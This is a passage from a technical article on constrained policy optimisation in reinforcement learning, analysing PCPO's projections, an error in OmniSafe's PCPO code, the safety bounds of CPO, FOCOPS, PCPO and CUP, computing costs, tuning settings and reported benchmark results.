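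More iterations are thus a sensible first remedy, but an inaccurate solve can't be the full explanation. When the conjugate gradient method starts from zero, its first iteration always returns a multiple of a. If the program uses that vector in both places where the update formula has L⁻¹a, the result is exactly the L2 projection. The L2 projection is therefore the KL projection with the crudest solve, stopped after one iteration. Yet on grid it kept the limit better than the KL projection with 10 iterations. Noise in the cost gradient, or larger errors in the linearised cost, must also have contributed.

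The number of iterations therefore determines where the correction falls between L2 and KL. Stopping early limits how far the correction follows the low-curvature directions, and damping has a similar effect. *KFCPO* (2025) avoids the iterative solve by using a Kronecker-factored approximation of the Fisher matrix, built from small matrices that are quick to invert. There is then no stopping point to choose, but the approximation introduces its own errors.

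For SPACE, the same researchers used the KL projection on the robot and car-racing tasks and the L2 projection on the traffic tasks, because it performed better there. They chose KL for the robots even though L2 had exceeded the limit less often on Ant.

### An error in OmniSafe's version

The PCPO code in OmniSafe offers only the KL projection and adds CPO's line search, with up to 200 step-size reductions. It also has an error in the reward step. The code solves Hx = g, so x is already H⁻¹g, but it then multiplies x by H and stores the result as `H_inv_g`. That product is equal or nearly equal to g, so the reward step becomes a plain gradient step with the scale meant for a natural-gradient step. The projection still corrects for the cost that the natural-gradient step would have caused.

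In the two-parameter example, the code computes a step of (−1.387, 0.014). The policy is exactly at its cost limit and needs no correction, but the step lowers the predicted cost by 1.37 and the reward by 0.68. The divergence is 0.0097, just inside the trust region, so a check on divergence would not catch the error. The log doesn't show it either, because `Misc/H_inv_g` records the length of the correct vector. Benchmark scores from this version of the code are therefore for a different algorithm from the published one. Using `x` in place of `H_inv_g` in the step restores the published update.

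A smaller error affects any implementation that stops the solves early. OmniSafe predicts the cost of the reward step as t times gᵀp, where p is the approximate solution for H⁻¹a. This equals the correct prediction, aᵀΔθ½, only if both solves are exact. Computing aᵀΔθ½ from the actual reward step takes one inner product, and the projected step then meets the linearised limit even if p is inaccurate.

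### Choosing a projection

KL is the better default because it has the right stationary points and a valid guarantee of improvement, though it requires one extra solve. L2 is worth trying when batches are small and the KL version keeps exceeding the limit. Yang and colleagues suggest choosing by the singular values of H and leave the details to future work. Their condition-number rule doesn't hold, so looking at the steps themselves is safer.

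1. Start with the KL projection and 10 conjugate gradient iterations. Measure how far the solution p is from solving Hp = a, which takes one more product with H. If the relative error is more than about a tenth (a rule of thumb, not a published threshold), go to 20 iterations or increase the damping.
2. On the same batches, compute the L2 step too. It needs no further solve. Both steps have the same predicted cost whenever the projection is active, so compare their predicted reward gᵀΔθ and their divergence.
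3. Compare the predicted change in cost with the change that the next batch shows. If the KL corrections regularly achieve much less than predicted although the solve is accurate, the cost gradient is probably too noisy. Larger batches or more damping may be enough. If they aren't, switch to L2.
4. With L2, add a line search on the divergence. When the old policy is feasible, reject any step with a negative predicted reward, because keeping the old policy is better and shortening the step won't change the sign.

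The following quantities are worth logging throughout. The example column refers to H = diag(0.01, 1).

| Quantity | In the example | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward, gᵀΔθ | KL +0.007, L2 −0.34 | A negative value at a feasible policy means the projection has undone the reward step |
| Final divergence divided by δ | KL 0.01, L2 23 | Far below 1, the update wastes the trust region; far above 1, the surrogates are unreliable |
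| ρ = r/√(qs) | 0.995 | Near 1, reward and cost conflict, and CPO would gain much more per update |
| Cosine of the angle between a and p | 0.71 | Near 1, the projections agree and L2 saves a solve at no loss |
| Relative error, ‖Hp − a‖/‖a‖ | 0.98 after one iteration, 0 after two | A high value means the KL projection is not yet a KL projection |
| Predicted and measured change in cost | – | A lasting gap points to noise, steps that are too long, or a wrong scale for a |

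OmniSafe already records q, r and s, which are enough to compute ρ. It also has entries named `Lambda_star` and `Nu_star`, but for PCPO these are placeholders fixed at 1, so they don't measure the rate at which the update trades reward for lower cost.

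## What the theoretical bounds guarantee at practical settings

CPO, FOCOPS, PCPO and CUP each have a theorem that bounds how far one update can exceed the cost limit. At the published settings, these bounds are larger than most of the cost limits, and a one-line argument that ignores the trust region gives a tighter bound. The theorems are more useful as a guide to choosing δ and γ than as a guarantee for a particular robot.

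All four descend from the bound that Achiam and colleagues proved for CPO:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ b + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the old policy's cost advantage averaged over the new policy's actions. It is unrelated to the critic's one-step error ε_t. If the new policy's actions in some state bring 0.2 more cost than the old policy's average, ε is at least 0.2.

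### Where the bound comes from

The surrogate constraint is inexact because it uses the old policy's states. Suppose the walker leans forward with probability 0.1 and, once leaning, sprints with probability 0.1. Only sprinting has a cost, which is 1, so the expected cost is 0.01, ignoring discounting. If a new policy raises both probabilities to 0.2, the true cost becomes 0.04. The surrogate adds 0.01 for each change and gives 0.03, because it omits the extra sprinting during the extra leaning.

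The proof limits this error in three steps.

1. Let Ā(s) be the new policy's expected cost advantage in state s, and let d and d′ be how often the old and new policies visit each state. The exact change in cost return is Σ d′(s)Ā(s) / (1 − γ), and the surrogate has d in place of d′. Since Ā never exceeds ε in size, the error is at most ε Σ|d′ − d| / (1 − γ).
2. The two policies reach different states only because they choose different actions. The total variation distance, TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities in a state. A changed action can alter every later state, which gives Σ|d′ − d| ≤ (2γ / (1 − γ)) E[TV].
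3. Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), turns this into a statement about the trust region. If the average KL divergence is at most δ, the average TV is at most √(δ/2).

Multiplying the three factors gives the allowance above b. The bound holds for any policy that meets the surrogate limit and stays in the trust region, because the proof doesn't require the new policy to be the best one available.

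Each step of the proof assumes the worst case, and the resulting overestimates multiply. In the two-step task at γ = 0.99, the surrogate's true error is about 0.01. The first two steps of the proof give a bound of 2.2 on this error, even though no policy in this task can have a cost return above 0.99.

### The allowance at published settings

The table applies the formula to the settings in the CPO, FOCOPS and PCPO papers. FOCOPS's theorem has the same form, and so does PCPO's when the old policy is feasible.

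| Experiments | γ | δ | Allowance above b | Allowance with no trust region | Cost limits | Largest ε for a 10% overshoot, at the highest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, circle and gather | 0.995 | 0.01 | 5,629ε | 200ε | 0.1 to 10 | 0.0002 |
| CPO, speed limits | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1,400ε | 100ε | 20 to 152 | 0.011 |
| FOCOPS, speed limits | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1,980ε | 100ε | 20 to 152 | 0.008 |
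| FOCOPS, circle | 0.995 | 0.04 | 11,257ε | 200ε | 50 | 0.0004 |
| PCPO, circle and gather | 0.995 | 0.0001 | 563ε | 200ε | 0.1 to 10 | 0.002 |
| PCPO, traffic | 0.999 | 0.0001 | 14,128ε | 1,000ε | 0 | – |

Zhang and colleagues set their speed limits at half the cost of an unconstrained agent, so a bound that lets the cost exceed the limit by 100% would permit a robot that ignores the limit altogether. For the bound to be tighter than that, ε must be below 0.014 for the lowest limit and 0.11 for the highest with CPO, or below 0.010 and 0.077 with FOCOPS.

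Such values are hard to guarantee. In the earlier three-action state, a policy that stopped at a divergence of 0.02 had an expected cost advantage of about 0.2. One such state raises the FOCOPS allowance to 396, against a limit of 81.89. The trust region does little to keep ε small because it limits only the average divergence, so a state that receives 1% of the visits can have a divergence of 100δ. ε also cannot be determined from a batch of data, because the batch may not include the worst state.

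The fifth column follows from the exact identity in step 1. Any new policy's cost return exceeds the old policy's by at most ε/(1 − γ), so from a feasible start it is at most b + ε/(1 − γ). This limit on the increase is 14 times tighter than the one in CPO's theorem at γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. The theorem gives a tighter bound only if √(2δ)γ is less than 1 − γ, which requires δ below about 0.00005 at γ = 0.99 and 0.000013 at γ = 0.995, smaller than any δ in the table.

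The theorem is also too weak to show that a correction works. Suppose the old policy's cost exceeds the limit b by e, and the update removes the whole excess according to the surrogate. The average of Ā then has magnitude at least (1 − γ)e, so ε must be at least (1 − γ)e too. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound on the new cost is therefore at least b + 14e, although the old cost was only b + e.

### What each theorem covers

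CPO's theorem applies to the exact solution of the update problem over any set of policies that contains the old one, including neural network policies. CPO's code solves a simplified version of this problem, then uses a line search to check the surrogate cost and the divergence. The bound holds for a step that passes both checks, provided the batch averages are accurate. It is not guaranteed for a recovery step, which may leave the surrogate cost above its limit. "Constrained Policy Optimization" also gives a corresponding bound on lost reward, but its proof additionally requires the old policy to be feasible.

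The FOCOPS bound applies to the target π* when the old policy is feasible and λ and ν come from the dual problem. It does not cover the network fitted to that target. With a hand-picked λ, the bound may not cover the target either, because the target can lie outside the trust region, as it would if every state were like the three-action state. A user can close part of this gap by checking the fitted network's surrogate cost and divergence, as CPO's line search does. This check doesn't require the matrix H.

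Yang and colleagues prove two bounds for PCPO, both for the KL projection only. The allowance is the same as CPO's when the update starts from a feasible policy. When it starts from an infeasible one, δ is replaced by δ + e²/(2s), where s = aᵀH⁻¹a as before. The extra term can be much larger than δ. In the simplified walker with an excess of 0.5, it raises the allowance from 563ε to almost 10,000ε at γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.0001.

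These proofs are approximate. They treat the KL divergence as symmetric, expand it to second order and drop a term that is small when δ is small. They also assume that the set of permitted policies is convex, which isn't generally true of the policies a network can represent. In the second theorem, the proof of the reward bound omits the expected reward advantage, as though it could not be negative, but PCPO's step from an infeasible policy can lower the predicted reward, as it did in the walker example.

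There is no theorem for the L2 projection, but CPO's proof depends only on the surrogate cost and the final divergence, so a user can measure that divergence and substitute it for δ in the formula. For the L2 step that ended at 23 times the permitted divergence, the allowance would be 4.8 times as large.

### CUP's theorem

CUP first improves reward with a penalty on divergence, then projects the result onto the policies that meet a cost constraint, using ordinary gradients for both steps. In *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) set out to extend CPO's theory to advantages estimated with GAE. Their constraint adds a safety margin to the surrogate cost, equal to a weight κ times the square root of the average divergence from the old policy. After simplification, their theorem's allowance is

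κ√(2χ) · γε(1 − β)(γβ(|S| − 1) + 1) / (1 − γ)²

Here χ is the divergence between the old and intermediate policies, β is the GAE parameter (λ in their paper) and |S| is the number of states. Their ε averages absolute one-step errors, so it is never smaller than CPO's.

The factor γβ(|S| − 1) + 1 equals 1 when β = 0. For any larger β it grows with the number of states, and in a continuous state space it has no finite value. At β = 1 the factor 1 − β is zero, so the product is undefined. All the robots in the CUP experiments have continuous states. Dividing the state space into cells makes the factor finite, but still too large for the bound to be useful. Ten values for each of the nine state variables of CPO's point robot give a billion states, and at β = 0.95 the product of the two factors containing β is about 47 million.

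The bound on overshoot also increases with κ, when it should decrease because a larger κ means a larger safety margin. At κ = 0 the margin disappears, yet the theorem guarantees no overshoot. The two-step task contradicts this guarantee. With β = 0 and a limit of 0.03, the new policy meets the surrogate constraint exactly but has a true cost of 0.04. Yang, Ji and colleagues infer that the updates become safe as κ and the corresponding reward penalty shrink to zero, but this doesn't follow. At β = 0, their earlier inequalities instead give an allowance of (√2γε/(1 − γ)² − κ) times the square root of the final divergence, which falls as κ rises.

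### What none of the four covers

All four theorems assume the cost return and the advantages are known. At γ = 0.99, an average error of 0.01 in the cost advantages changes the predicted cost return by 1, more than half of the walker's remaining room of 1.89. The estimate of J_C also has error. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 10, an average over two episodes has a standard error of about 7.

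The theorems, like the limit b, apply to expected cost, so individual episodes can still exceed b. They also apply only to the discounted sum. The violation they allow grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so they give no finite guarantee for undiscounted totals. Yang and colleagues, however, plot undiscounted violations against PCPO's limits.

The allowances do not add up over a training run, because each update's bound starts again from b. But CPO's guarantee does not hold when it has to take a recovery step, and no theorem limits the total violation during training. The risk of a bad estimate also grows with the number of updates. If each of the roughly 488 updates in a million-step FOCOPS run had an independent 1% chance of a serious estimation error, the chance of completing the run without one would be under 1%.

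### The bounds as a guide to design

Even so, the theory identifies a useful quantity to control. Earlier trust-region theory used the largest divergence between the old and new policies in any state, which can't be measured on a robot. Achiam and colleagues replaced it with the average divergence over the old policy's states, which can be estimated from a batch of data and which existing algorithms already limited.

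Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 multiplies the allowance by four at the same ε. Reducing δ usually reduces ε as well, and if both shrink together, the allowance falls roughly in proportion to δ rather than to its square root. If every state resembled the three-action state and changed by the same divergence, bringing the worst-case allowance down to a tenth of the walker's limit would require a δ of about 0.0003. The FOCOPS setting is over 60 times larger than this.

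Achiam and colleagues describe an update that, given exact estimates, is certain to keep the cost within its limit. It adds the whole worst-case error, a coefficient times the square root of the divergence, to the surrogate cost. They rejected it because the steps would be too small. With γ = 0.99 and an assumed ε of 0.2, the coefficient is about 2,800. If the walker has room for 1.89 more cost, the divergence can be at most 0.0000005, even if the surrogate predicts no added cost. That is about 22,000 times smaller than CPO's usual δ. The trust region allows faster learning but does not guarantee that the cost stays within the limit.

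In experiments, the overshoot is far smaller than the theoretical bounds. On the speed-limit tasks, the final average cost of FOCOPS exceeded the limit by at most about 3%. These results are evidence about the robots tested, and the theorems do not explain why the overshoot was so small.

### Newer guarantees

C-TRPO, introduced by Milosevic and colleagues, changes the shape of the trust region by adding to the KL divergence a term that grows without bound as a policy's cost approaches the limit. The region then contains only safe policies, which in principle removes the overshoot instead of bounding it. But the algorithm must estimate a new policy's cost before running it, so in practice estimation errors can let unsafe policies into the region. The construction also needs a safe policy to start from.

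*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) constrains the probability that an individual episode's cost exceeds a limit b. Its method, Canary, bounds this probability with Cantelli's inequality, which uses only the mean and standard deviation of the episode cost and holds whatever the shape of the distribution. The bound guarantees a probability of at most p only if the mean is at least √(1/p − 1) standard deviations below b. For p = 0.02 this is seven standard deviations, so with a limit of 150 and a standard deviation of 10, the mean can be at most 80.

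Canary has to predict how an update will change both the mean and the variance of the episode cost. It therefore adds the cost accumulated so far to the robot's state, so that the squared episode cost can be expressed as a sum of per-step terms. A CPO-style update can then handle both quantities.

The theorem for Canary has the same constant as CPO's, √(2δ)γ/(1 − γ)², and also does not account for estimation error. The experiments use undiscounted costs, which make this constant infinite, so the theorem guarantees nothing about their results. Still, with p = 0.02 and 30 runs on each of three tasks, 82 of the 90 runs averaged a violation probability within the target over the second half of training.

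This safety reduced the reward. On a four-legged robot with a limited battery, Canary earned 81, while a version of CPO that constrained the same probability directly earned 203 but exceeded the 2% target in every run. Canary did not fully meet its own constraint either, which required the mean to be seven standard deviations below the limit. The mean was typically 6.1 standard deviations below, yet only 0.2% of episodes exceeded the limit. The robot stayed within the 2% target because Cantelli's inequality allows for worse distributions than this one. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would have put the risk at around one in a billion, so assuming normality would have been far too optimistic.

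*CSPO* shows that, under smoothness assumptions and with suitable learning rates, its updates converge to a point where the constraint violation and the remaining gradient are both below a chosen tolerance. The number of steps grows with the sixth power of the inverse tolerance, so halving the tolerance takes 64 times as many steps. The analysis assumes a cap on the cost multiplier, which the published pseudocode doesn't include. The analysis also covers a single surrogate problem, whereas the algorithm builds a new one from each batch, so it doesn't bound the true cost of the policies that the robot runs during training.

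## Computing time, memory and coding effort

FOCOPS needs about a quarter as much arithmetic as CPO per policy update. With the small networks common in this field, this barely reduces running time, because simulating the robot takes far longer than updating the policy. FOCOPS is also easier to code, but it has more settings to tune.

### The arithmetic in one update

Computation can be measured in sample gradients, where one sample gradient is the work of differentiating the policy's loss for one recorded step. In the speed-limit experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a batch has 2,048 steps. FOCOPS passes over it ten times in minibatches of 64, which makes 320 policy steps and 20,480 sample gradients. CPO computes two gradients over the whole batch, one for reward and one for cost, and then solves two linear systems, each of which takes ten products of H and a vector. Each product requires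 differentiating twice, so the table counts it as two gradients.

| Method | Policy work in one update | Sample gradients | Per robot step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 320 minibatch steps | 20,480 | 10 |
| CUP | Two loops of 320 minibatch steps | 40,960 | 20 |
| PCPO with L2 | 2 full gradients, 10 products with H | 45,056 | 22 |
| PCPO with KL | 2 full gradients, 20 products with H | 86,016 | 42 |
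| CPO | 2 full gradients, 20 products with H, line search | 86,016 plus line search | 42 |

The table's figures are for updates in which no loop stops early and both of CUP's loops run for ten epochs. CPO's line search adds up to ten forward passes over the batch, equivalent to at most 6,800 more sample gradients if a forward pass takes a third as much computation as a gradient. The last column depends only on the number of epochs and conjugate gradient iterations, so the ratio of 4.2 between CPO and FOCOPS is the same for any batch size or network.

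Implementation details can change this ratio a lot. CPO and the KL version of PCPO can skip the second solve whenever the reward step alone meets the limit, which cuts their count to 45,056. A program can also compute the products with H on a tenth of the recorded states. CPO would then need about 12,300 sample gradients, fewer than FOCOPS, but H would be noisier. Raising the conjugate gradient iterations from 10 to 20, as Yang and colleagues did on their traffic-light task, increases the count for PCPO with KL to about 168,000. They also reuse the reward step's Fisher matrix in the KL projection to save computation, but this saves little when the program only multiplies by H, because the second solve still needs its own ten products.

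The early-stopping rule in FOCOPS adds computation that is easy to overlook, because it averages the KL divergence over the whole batch. One check per epoch adds about 6,800 sample gradients. A check after every minibatch step would add about 218,000, ten times as many as the training itself uses, and FOCOPS would then need more computation than CPO. Checking once per epoch, or on the current minibatch only, avoids this.

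Training the critics can take more computation than updating the policy. Zhang and colleagues list 80 training iterations for CPO's critics and one per minibatch for FOCOPS's. They give no minibatch size for CPO, so each iteration presumably covers the full batch. If so, training the two critics takes about 328,000 sample gradients per update in CPO and 41,000 in FOCOPS. Critic training would then be most of CPO's computation in this set-up. It is separate from CPO's second-order policy update, and a user could reduce it.

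### Why programs never store H

The Humanoid robot in these experiments has 376 state variables and 17 action variables. A policy network with two hidden layers of 64 units, plus one adjustable standard deviation per action, has 29,410 parameters. H would have 865 million entries and take up 3.5 gigabytes at four bytes each, compared with 0.12 megabytes for the network. With two layers of 1,024 units, the policy would have 1.45 million parameters and H would need 8.4 terabytes.

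Computing the full matrix H would be as impractical as storing it. Each product with H can give one column, so the smaller Humanoid network would require 29,410 products, compared with 20 for CPO's two solves. The conjugate gradient method stores only four vectors the length of the parameter list (the current solution, the remaining error, the search direction and the latest product), which take up less than half a megabyte here.

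In practice, the main memory demand comes from the network's intermediate outputs, which automatic differentiation stores until it no longer needs them. FOCOPS stores them for 64 steps at a time, while a simple CPO program stores them for the whole batch. For a batch of 100,000 steps and two layers of 1,024 units, one copy takes 0.8 gigabytes, and differentiating twice requires several copies. If this exceeds the memory of a graphics card (GPU), the program can split the batch and average the partial products, since H is an average over states.

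### Measured running times

One of Yang, Ji and colleagues' arguments for CUP is that the inverse Fisher matrix makes each CPO or PCPO update computationally demanding. OmniSafe's *Efficiency* page has relevant timings, but only for CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. The test ran both methods in four libraries on a navigation task with a point-like robot. The times are in seconds per epoch, averaged over ten epochs. Each epoch consists of collecting 20,000 robot steps and updating once.

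| Library | PPO-Lagrangian, 64×64 | CPO, 64×64 | PPO-Lagrangian, 1024×1024 | CPO, 1024×1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-starter-agents | 51.64 | 50.70 | 63.99 | 83.09 |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | 46.25 | 47.24 | 107.50 | 134.12 |
| SafePO | 15.91 | 16.50 | 20.84 | 19.72 |
| OmniSafe | 10.59 | 10.06 | 14.02 | 12.28 |

With 64×64 networks, the run times of CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are within 5% of each other in every library, and CPO is faster in two. The test setup favored PPO-Lagrangian, because OmniSafe allowed only one pass over the data to keep early stopping from distorting the times. PPO-Lagrangian therefore needed one policy sample gradient per robot step instead of the usual ten, while CPO still needed about 42 if it used ten conjugate gradient iterations.

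CPO's extra arithmetic noticeably increases computing time only with the larger network, in the two libraries that don't use the GPU. CPO takes 30% (19 seconds) longer than PPO-Lagrangian in one and 25% (27 seconds) longer in the other. The larger network has over a hundred times as many parameters as the small one. If the extra time shrinks in proportion, CPO's second-order work on the small network takes less than 0.3 seconds out of about 50, which is less than the variation between epochs.

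With large networks on the GPU, CPO is faster than PPO-Lagrangian by 5% in SafePO and 12% in OmniSafe, probably because a GPU handles a few large operations much better than many small ones. In this test, PPO-Lagrangian makes 313 sequential minibatch steps, while CPO makes a few dozen passes over the full batch. The two GPU libraries' times rose by 20% to 32% with network size, so OmniSafe's description of them as almost unaffected is too generous.

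Small operations are slow on an ordinary processor too. If every call to the differentiation software has a fixed overhead of a millisecond and the processor performs 100 billion operations a second, CPO's update for the small Humanoid network takes about 0.15 seconds of arithmetic and 0.05 seconds of overhead. Under the same assumptions, FOCOPS takes about 0.04 seconds of arithmetic and 0.32 seconds of overhead, so it is slower despite doing about a quarter of the arithmetic. These figures are illustrative, but they show why an operation count alone isn't enough to predict which method finishes first.

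The choice of library affects speed more than the choice between these two methods. OmniSafe runs CPO on the small network five times as fast as Safety-starter-agents, OpenAI's 2019 library. OmniSafe simulates ten copies of the task at once and trains two agents in parallel. Training the second agent in parallel may also explain part of OmniSafe's lead over SafePO, which simulates several copies too.

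OmniSafe's comparison leaves out FOCOPS, CUP and PCPO, but their operations give a rough idea of their computing time. FOCOPS replaces PPO's clip with a KL term computed directly from the network's outputs, so each minibatch step should take about as long as in PPO-Lagrangian. CUP adds the time of a second loop. PCPO should take slightly less time than CPO because it needs no line search.

Faster simulators will make the update a larger share of total computing time. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes robot-hand tasks that run many copies in parallel on the GPU, and tasks with camera images as input. Image-processing networks need much more arithmetic per sample, so a factor of four in policy work could noticeably affect the total. On a physical robot running at 50 steps a second, collecting 2,048 steps takes 41 seconds, so no plausible saving in the update would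 matter.

### What each method adds to a PPO program

Many users will start from a working PPO program, which already collects data, estimates advantages and trains a policy in minibatches. All the constrained methods also need a cost critic, cost advantages and an estimate of J_C. With these in place, PPO-Lagrangian needs only a few more lines of code to subtract νA_C from the advantage and update ν.

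FOCOPS adds little to PPO-Lagrangian. It stores the old policy's outputs for every recorded state, uses a KL-penalised loss instead of the clipped one, and applies the mask.

CUP can keep PPO's loop unchanged, because the practical version in the paper's appendix uses PPO's clipped objective for the reward step. The program then saves the intermediate policy's outputs and runs a second loop, whose loss combines the distance from the intermediate policy with the cost weighted by the Lagrange multiplier. The published formula for the cost advantage's one-step error contains the reward where the cost should be. The projection formula also starts from the old parameters θ_k, whereas a program that goes straight from one loop to the next starts from the intermediate policy. If early stopping cuts the second loop short, starting from the intermediate policy leaves most of the cost uncorrected,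 while starting from θ_k loses most of the reward gain.

CPO replaces PPO's policy optimiser. The programmer has to write code that packs all parameters into one vector and unpacks them, multiplies vectors by H, runs the conjugate gradient method, picks the right case of the dual, and performs the line search. PCPO needs the same routines for H, but it replaces the case analysis with one formula, and the line search is optional.

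Errors in the second-order code are hard to find because the program usually keeps running. A typical one concerns the KL divergence that defines H. At the start of an update the old and new policies are the same network, and the programmer has to freeze the outputs of one of them. Otherwise the software differentiates both, the divergence is zero for all parameters, and every product with H is zero, leaving only the damping. With damping of 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the proposed step is then a plain gradient step of length 1.41, whatever the size of the gradient. The line search may shorten the step enough for it to be accepted, and the robot may still learn something.

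A few tests catch most such errors before any training:

- For a bell-curve policy whose standard deviations don't depend on the state, the entry of H for the logarithm of each standard deviation is exactly 2. Multiplying H by a vector with a 1 in that place and zeros elsewhere should return 2 plus the damping there, and zeros everywhere else.
- For any two vectors u and v, uᵀHv should equal vᵀHu.
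- When CPO ignores the cost limit, the measured KL divergence of the full step should be close to δ. A value of 2δ or δ/2 points to a misplaced factor of two.
- The simplified walker, with H = diag(4, 1), has known answers for excesses of −0.5, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, which together cover the main cases of CPO's dual.

A batch without any cost needs separate handling. On hazard tasks, a careful policy may avoid every hazard for thousands of steps, and the cost gradient a can then be zero. CPO and PCPO divide by a quantity that is then also zero, so the program should check for this case and take the plain reward step. FOCOPS doesn't have this division, but it rescales the cost advantages to a standard deviation of 1. In a batch without cost, the rescaling magnifies the critic's small errors until they affect the update as much as real costs would, while ν is above zero.

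Ready-made code removes much of this work. OmniSafe includes all four methods, and SafePO puts each algorithm in its own file, which makes it easier to read and modify. Ji, Zhou and colleagues built OmniSafe partly because such implementations are complex. OmniSafe's PCPO reward step contains an error, so the tests are worth running on library code too.

### Settings to tune

CPO and PCPO have fewer settings than the first-order methods. The table omits settings that all the methods share, such as the discount factor, GAE parameters, batch size and critic settings.

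| Method | Settings for the policy and the multiplier | Number |
|---|---|---|
| PCPO | δ, damping, conjugate gradient iterations, type of projection | 4 |
| CPO | δ, damping, conjugate gradient iterations, line-search factor and maximum reductions | 5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Policy learning rate, minibatch size, epochs, clip range, and the learning rate, initial value and cap of ν | 7 |
| FOCOPS | Policy learning rate, minibatch size, epochs, λ, δ, and the same three for ν | 8 |
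| CUP | Policy learning rate, minibatch size, epochs, clip range, early-stopping bound, safety-margin weight κ, and the same three for ν | 9 |

FOCOPS can reuse the learning rate, minibatch size and number of epochs from a well-tuned PPO program, but it adds five settings, as many as CPO does. CPO's are mostly numerical tolerances for which the usual defaults often work, while FOCOPS's λ and learning rate for ν affect how the robot learns. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues chose the cap on ν from six values for FOCOPS and each of the two Lagrangian baselines, and chose λ with a sweep. They report no such search for CPO.

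CUP is the hardest to set up from its paper. The table of settings omits the clip range, κ and the weight of the reward step's divergence penalty. It lists a temperature of 1.5, the same as for FOCOPS, although CUP's update formulas contain no temperature.

CPO has no learning rate for ν, which is an advantage when the units of cost change. If a user records the walker's speed in centimetres per second instead of metres, the excess e and the cost gradient a both become 100 times larger, ν becomes 100 times smaller, and CPO takes the same step. PCPO's step doesn't change either. In FOCOPS, the rescaled cost advantages stay the same but ν moves 100 times as fast, so the user has to divide the learning rate for ν by 100.

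Yang and colleagues describe PCPO as needing no hyperparameter tuning. This is fair in comparison with methods that need a penalty weight or a learning rate for one, but the PCPO experiments use a cost GAE parameter of 1.0 on three tasks and 0.5 on the other three.

Tuning can take far more computing time than the updates themselves. Zhang and colleagues tested ten values of λ on six tasks for a million steps each, which is at least 60 million steps in total. At the speeds in OmniSafe's comparison, 60 million steps take about 9 hours in the fastest library and 43 in the slowest. By the same rough arithmetic as before, CPO's extra operations add about one minute to a million-step run on the small Humanoid network.

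## Results reported by the methods' own authors

In the FOCOPS paper, FOCOPS earns more reward than CPO on all eight tasks and ends close to the cost limit on each. In the CUP paper, CUP beats both CPO and FOCOPS on all five locomotion tasks. But the two papers report very different scores for the methods they share. In the CUP paper, CPO probably had to meet a speed limit about ten times stricter than CUP's on at least three tasks. The evidence that FOCOPS beats CPO therefore comes mainly from the FOCOPS paper, and whether CUP beats FOCOPS is unsettled.

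### How to read a cost result

A results table usually gives an average over several training runs, each with its own random seed. A policy that meets the limit on average can still exceed it in most episodes. If nine episodes in ten have a cost of 27 and the tenth has a cost of 7, the average is 25. The average is also 25 if nine episodes have a cost of 10 and the tenth has a cost of 160. Both policies are feasible under a limit of 25, but the first exceeds it by 2 in most episodes, while the second exceeds it by 135 in one episode out of ten. Neither the FOCOPS paper nor the CUP paper gives the share of episodes above the limit.

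Averaging over seeds also hides failures. Zhang and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals over ten seeds. These intervals measure uncertainty in the mean, and individual runs vary more, with a standard deviation about 1.7 times the ± figure. On Walker2d, FOCOPS's mean final cost is 81.27 ± 1.33, just under the limit of 81.89. If the costs are roughly normally distributed across seeds, about four seeds in ten ended above the limit. The intervals are also too narrow, since the standard formula for ten runs would make them about a fifth wider. Yang, Ji and colleagues don't define their ± figures.

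Averaging over time smooths out oscillation. The FOCOPS learning curves show the mean of the last 100 episodes, which span about 49 successive policies if each runs to full length. A cost that swings between 20% above and 20% below the limit within that window can look as if it stays at the limit. The CUP results average over the last 500 iterations, or 2.5 million robot steps. Final figures also leave out violations early in training, such as those on Swimmer, where FOCOPS starts from a policy that breaks the limit. Anyone training on a physical robot would want to know the total cost above the limit over the whole run.

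The cost measures discounted speed, so speed late in an episode counts for little. FOCOPS's walker earned a reward of 2,486 in episodes of at most 1,000 steps. Staying upright earns 1 per step, so at least 1,486 came from forward speed, and the robot averaged at least 1.49 metres per second. Yet its discounted cost of 81.27 corresponds to a steady 0.81 metres per second. Both figures can be right only if the robot starts slowly and speeds up later. It met its limit while averaging over 80% more than the steady speed that the limit allows.

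### The FOCOPS experiments

Zhang and colleagues compared FOCOPS with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable cost multiplier to TRPO. They used the six speed-limit tasks and two circle tasks, in which each step outside the safe strip has a cost of 1. Each table cell below gives reward, then cost.

| Task | Limit | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
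| Ant | 103.12 | 1,291 / 98.8 | 1,586 / 107.8 | 1,406 / 100.3 | 1,830 / 102.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 151.99 | 1,141 / 151.5 | 1,622 / 164.9 | 1,471 / 150.1 | 1,612 / 152.4 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 82.75 | 1,434 / 81.3 | 750 / 87.6 | 1,167 / 80.4 | 1,953 / 81.8 |
| Humanoid | 20.14 | 471 / 18.9 | 4,062 / 19.2 | 3,953 / 15.8 | 4,530 / 18.6 |
| Swimmer | 24.52 | 29.7 / 24.7 | 21.2 / 28.6 | 20.3 / 23.9 | 31.9 / 25.3 |
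| Walker2d | 81.89 | 2,074 / 81.7 | 1,153 / 80.8 | 1,040 / 78.1 | 2,486 / 81.3 |
| Ant circle | 50 | 637 / 50.4 | 417 / 50.4 | 391 / 50.0 | 966 / 49.9 |
| Humanoid circle | 50 | 1,025 / 50.3 | 698 / 49.6 | 671 / 47.9 | 1,106 / 49.9 |

FOCOPS got more reward than CPO on every task, from 10% more on HalfCheetah to 147% more on Ant circle, and their confidence intervals for reward never overlap. CPO stayed within all six speed limits. FOCOPS exceeded HalfCheetah's by 0.2% and Swimmer's by 3%, both less than the uncertainty in the means. TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded four of the limits, by up to 17%.

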